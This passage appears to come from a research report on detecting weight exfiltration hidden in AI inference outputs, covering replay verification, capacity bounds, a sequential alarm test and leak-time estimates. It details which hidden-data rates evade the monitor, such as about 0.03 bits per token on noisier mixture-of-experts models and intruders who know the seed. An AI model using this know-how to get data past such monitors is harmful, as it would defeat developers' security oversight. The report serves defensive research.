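The gap is the one Karvonen and colleagues use, σ is the assumed size of the rounding errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. A matching token has a gap of zero and scores ln(½), or about −0.69. Larger gaps give lower scores. With σ = 1 and a threshold of −5, a token passes if its gap is less than about 3.5 (own arithmetic).

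The developer sets the threshold by scoring honest answers and deciding how many false flags it can accept. It can then count, at each position, how many tokens would have passed. If N tokens would pass, a server that wants to avoid a flag can convey at most log₂(N) bits there. That is zero bits if only one token passes and one bit if two do. Adding this up over the whole answer gives the most it could carry without a flag:

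maximum hidden data = sum over all positions of log₂(number of tokens that would pass)

For example, if two tokens pass at 2 per cent of positions and only one passes everywhere else, the limit is 0.02 bits per token (own arithmetic). The limit holds for any method the intruder uses, so the developer doesn't have to guess which one. It assumes that the accomplice knows the seed and can reproduce the model's probabilities, which most real accomplices probably couldn't do.

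To reduce false flags, Rinberg and colleagues sort tokens into three classes. A token that passes the threshold is safe. A token that fails is suspicious if it is among the model's highest-ranked candidates, such as the top eight, and dangerous otherwise. With a cutoff of eight, a suspicious token can convey at most log₂(8) = 3 bits, so a few of them add little to the total.

The rule was tested on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule left less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum capacity for hidden data, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. In the paper's example of a one-terabyte model and a service that sends a terabyte a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

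The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate behind this result below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but its introduction puts it at 10⁻² per cent. The plots show the rate in per cent, which supports the introduction. The rule therefore wrongly flags about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous.

The 200-fold slowdown assumes that, without replay, a server could send arbitrary tokens carrying 16 bits each. Replay cuts this to half a per cent, or 0.08 bits per token. But arbitrary tokens would read as gibberish, which customers or a simple perplexity filter would notice. Natural-looking text might carry 1.5 bits per token, and compared with that rate, replay slows the theft by a factor of about 19 (own arithmetic). That is still a large gain, and replay requires no change to the answers customers receive.

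The tests also used ordinary prompts, but an accomplice can send any prompt. Rinberg and colleagues call it an open question how many tokens would pass the check if an attacker chose the prompts. A prompt that produced many near-ties would raise the limit. They also tested longer prompts, up to 12,000 tokens, and the results were only slightly worse.

### Adding up evidence across answers

At a false-positive rate of one token in 10,000, about 4 per cent of honest 400-token answers contain a token that the rule classifies as dangerous (own arithmetic). A developer can't treat each of these answers as a theft. Rinberg and colleagues leave the developer to decide how to combine flags from many answers and when to act on them.

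Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a way to do this. They first replay answers from a period when the developer trusts its servers, and measure how often an honest answer contains a mismatch. The plain count isn't very informative, because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers had at least one mismatch, depending on the model. They therefore also count just the mismatches at positions where the two leading candidates had clearly different scores, since rounding errors rarely cause these. They run a separate test for each of seven minimum gaps between the scores.

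Each test starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after every replayed answer:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of the kind the test counts, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The weight λ controls how much each answer changes the evidence. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers, and keeps it at zero unless mismatches have been more frequent than q. It also caps λ so that no single answer can cut the evidence by more than half.

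Suppose q is 20 per cent and λ is 2. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.6, and one without multiplies it by 0.6. If exactly 20 per cent of answers have a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an intruder's changes raise the share to 60 per cent, the evidence typically passes 200 after about 15 answers (own arithmetic, with invented rates).

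The alarm goes off when the average of the seven evidence values reaches 200. On honest traffic, this average behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games with fair or unfavourable odds. The chance that the gambler ever has 200 coins is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent, however long the game lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5 per cent for the chance that they underestimated the honest rate, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. A cumulative-sum test on traffic volumes, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

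The tests covered four models and two kinds of intruder. The weaker intruder doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the verifier expects. The stronger one knows the seed and can make its changes look more like ordinary noise. Each setting was tested on 1,000 streams of 250 answers, drawn at random from a pool of 250 test answers. The table shows the results for the stronger intruder at the highest leak rate tested.

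| Model | Honest tokens that don't match | Weaker intruder: median answers until alarm | Stronger intruder: leak rate | Stronger intruder: streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 bits per token | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 bits per token | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 bits per token | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 bits per token | 0% |

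The monitor caught the weaker intruder in every stream and raised no false alarms. Against the stronger one, it worked well on the two models with little noise and hardly at all on the two noisier ones. Even on the less noisy models, it missed most or all leaks of about 0.01 bits per token or less. Both noisier models use a mixture-of-experts design, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to conclude that the design is the cause.

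The 1,000 streams reuse the same 250 answers in different orders and combinations. They show that the result doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate experiments.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also ran the earlier three-class rule as an immediate alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. In the weaker intruder's test, it raised an alarm on every honest stream and missed the intruder completely. The published false-positive rate of one in 10,000 tokens would predict the false alarms, because 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 70,000 tokens, which gives seven false positives (own arithmetic). The rule missed the intruder because the model ranked the altered tokens highly, so they counted as suspicious and never as dangerous.

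This is a fair objection to using the rule as an alarm, but Rinberg and colleagues didn't propose that use. An alarm that also counted suspicious tokens might well have caught the weaker intruder, since honest traffic contained few of them. The comparison doesn't refute the capacity bound, but it shows that a developer needs a sound way to combine the flags before relying on them.

### How long the remaining leak would take

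At 0.03 bits per token, about the rate that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8 trillion ÷ 0.03 = 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The table compares this with the other leak rates. Its figures are for an intruder who alters every answer, and are based on the estimate that OpenAI's APIs produce 1.35 trillion output tokens a day. The figures for the narrower channel also use the earlier assumption that one model at one site produces a fiftieth of those tokens (own arithmetic).

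| Leak rate | 1 TB through all of OpenAI's APIs | 1 TB through one model at one site | 130 GB through one model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits per token (natural-looking text, no replay) | 4 days | 198 days | 26 days |
| 0.08 bits per token (Rinberg and colleagues' limit) | 74 days | 10 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.03 bits per token (missed by the monitor) | 198 days | 27 years | 3.5 years |

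If an intruder controlled only one site, the model would be obsolete before the full file had been sent out. The theft would be fast enough to worry about only if the intruder had taken over an entire large service or could make do with a heavily compressed copy.

A stream of 250 answers is also a very short test, since leaking even the 130-gigabyte copy would take about 87 billion answers of 400 tokens at 0.03 bits per token (own arithmetic). A monitor that misses a leak in the first 250 answers may catch it in the next 10,000, but only if mismatches are more common than the upper estimate q. Otherwise, the evidence never builds up, however long the monitor runs.

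The developer can improve its chances of detecting a leak by measuring the honest rate more precisely. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues based q on 125 answers. If 75 per cent of those contained a mismatch, the upper estimate would be about ten percentage points higher, which leaves an intruder a lot of room to hide data. With 12,500 answers, it would be only about one point higher (own arithmetic). A large developer could easily replay that many honest answers, so some of the leaks missed in the experiment might be detectable in practice.

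Slow leaks are a much bigger problem for small secrets than for model weights. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 21 answers of 400 tokens (own arithmetic). Rinberg and colleagues point out that an intruder who already has an encrypted backup of the weights may need only the key. Developers have to keep the keys to such backups away from inference servers, because neither replay nor a cap on outbound data can protect something so small.

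### What the developer has to trust

Both papers assume that the intruder controls the inference server but not the system that checks it. In particular, they rely on the following.

- The verification server runs the correct software, and the intruder has no access to it.
- The log contains every answer exactly as the customer received it, and nobody can change it later.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the developer will check.
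- A trusted source generates the seeds. An intruder who could choose them could convey data through answers that match perfectly.
- The server has no side channels, such as the timing of messages.

The log is probably the hardest of these to get right. If the inference server writes its own log, it can record the model's real answer and send a different one. The gateway therefore has to keep the log, at a point every answer passes through. If a service hides its model's reasoning from customers, the log also has to include that reasoning, because the verifier can't work out the next token without all the text before it.

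The verification server holds another copy of the weights, which could be stolen from there too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the server and letting out little more than its verdicts. It can run simple, slow software that engineers can inspect closely, since no customer is waiting for its results. They also suggest having independent teams run several verification servers, so that an intruder would have to break into all of them.

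Karvonen and colleagues found that replay works best if the verifier uses the same processors and software as the server. But two identical systems are likely to have the same security flaws, so an intruder who has broken into one may be able to break into the other. A verifier built differently is easier to trust, but its outputs will differ from the server's more often even when nothing is wrong, which makes it easier for an intruder to hide data in the mismatches.

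Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' guarantee also requires that the honest rate be measured when no intruder is altering answers. Otherwise, the leak becomes part of the monitor's baseline. The 1 per cent limit on false alarms no longer holds if the developer changes its hardware or software, or if customers start asking for different things. A company that updates its service every week would have to recalibrate after each update, and each time it could mistake a leak for noise.

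Replaying an answer after it has been sent can't bring back the data hidden in it. Rinberg and colleagues discuss holding answers until they pass the check, limiting how much a flagged account can receive, and isolating machines that repeatedly produce suspicious tokens. Holding every answer would mean replaying all traffic instead of a small sample. If a theft needs billions of answers, cutting off the account or server after the first few hundred would work almost as well as holding every answer.

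Developers have a reason to build such a system even if they don't expect a theft. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Replay would reveal bugs like this the same way it would reveal an intruder's changes. That makes the cost easier to justify, but it also means many genuine alarms will be caused by bugs.

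### From small test models to frontier services

The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many. Extrapolating from one to the other is unreliable, because the noise depends on the processors, the software and the load as well as on the model. The noisiest of the four models that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested was one of the smaller ones.

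Some evidence suggests that commercial services are noisier than a laboratory setup. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and compared the answers token by token. The answers split at about 5 per cent of the points they reached, compared with only 0.2 per cent for a small Llama model run on the researchers' own machines. Using one prompt and two different models limits the comparison, but a 25-fold difference is too large to ignore.

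Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' setup had especially little noise because their server handled one request at a time. Commercial servers handle many at once, which changes the order of calculations, and Rinberg and colleagues call these changes the most common source of noise. The experiment also limited prompts and answers to 512 tokens each, while the average request on OpenRouter has more than 6,000 prompt tokens. The detection rates could therefore be worse on a real service.

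Many services also speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. None of the three papers tested this. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, even if the large model would have chosen another. More tokens would then pass the check, which would give an intruder more room to hide data. Rinberg and colleagues think the developer could replay the small model's part as well, but this would make the verifier more complicated. Images and audio would need separate methods, because all the published results are for text.

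Another approach is to remove the noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that the differences between honest runs aren't random but come from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce exactly by simulating the processor. The abstract lists steganography among the attacks that become possible when a verifier has to accept approximate matches. If the verifier could reproduce every answer exactly, a single wrong token would prove that something had changed, and the capacity bound for the answers it checks would fall to zero.

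This works only if the developer records the right information about each calculation and the server's software avoids operations whose order nobody can reconstruct. Thinking Machines instead changed the software so that the order of calculations no longer depends on the number of requests. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this gives identical results as long as the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same. A developer that serves one model on several types of processor would need a matching verifier for each, or would still have to tolerate some noise.
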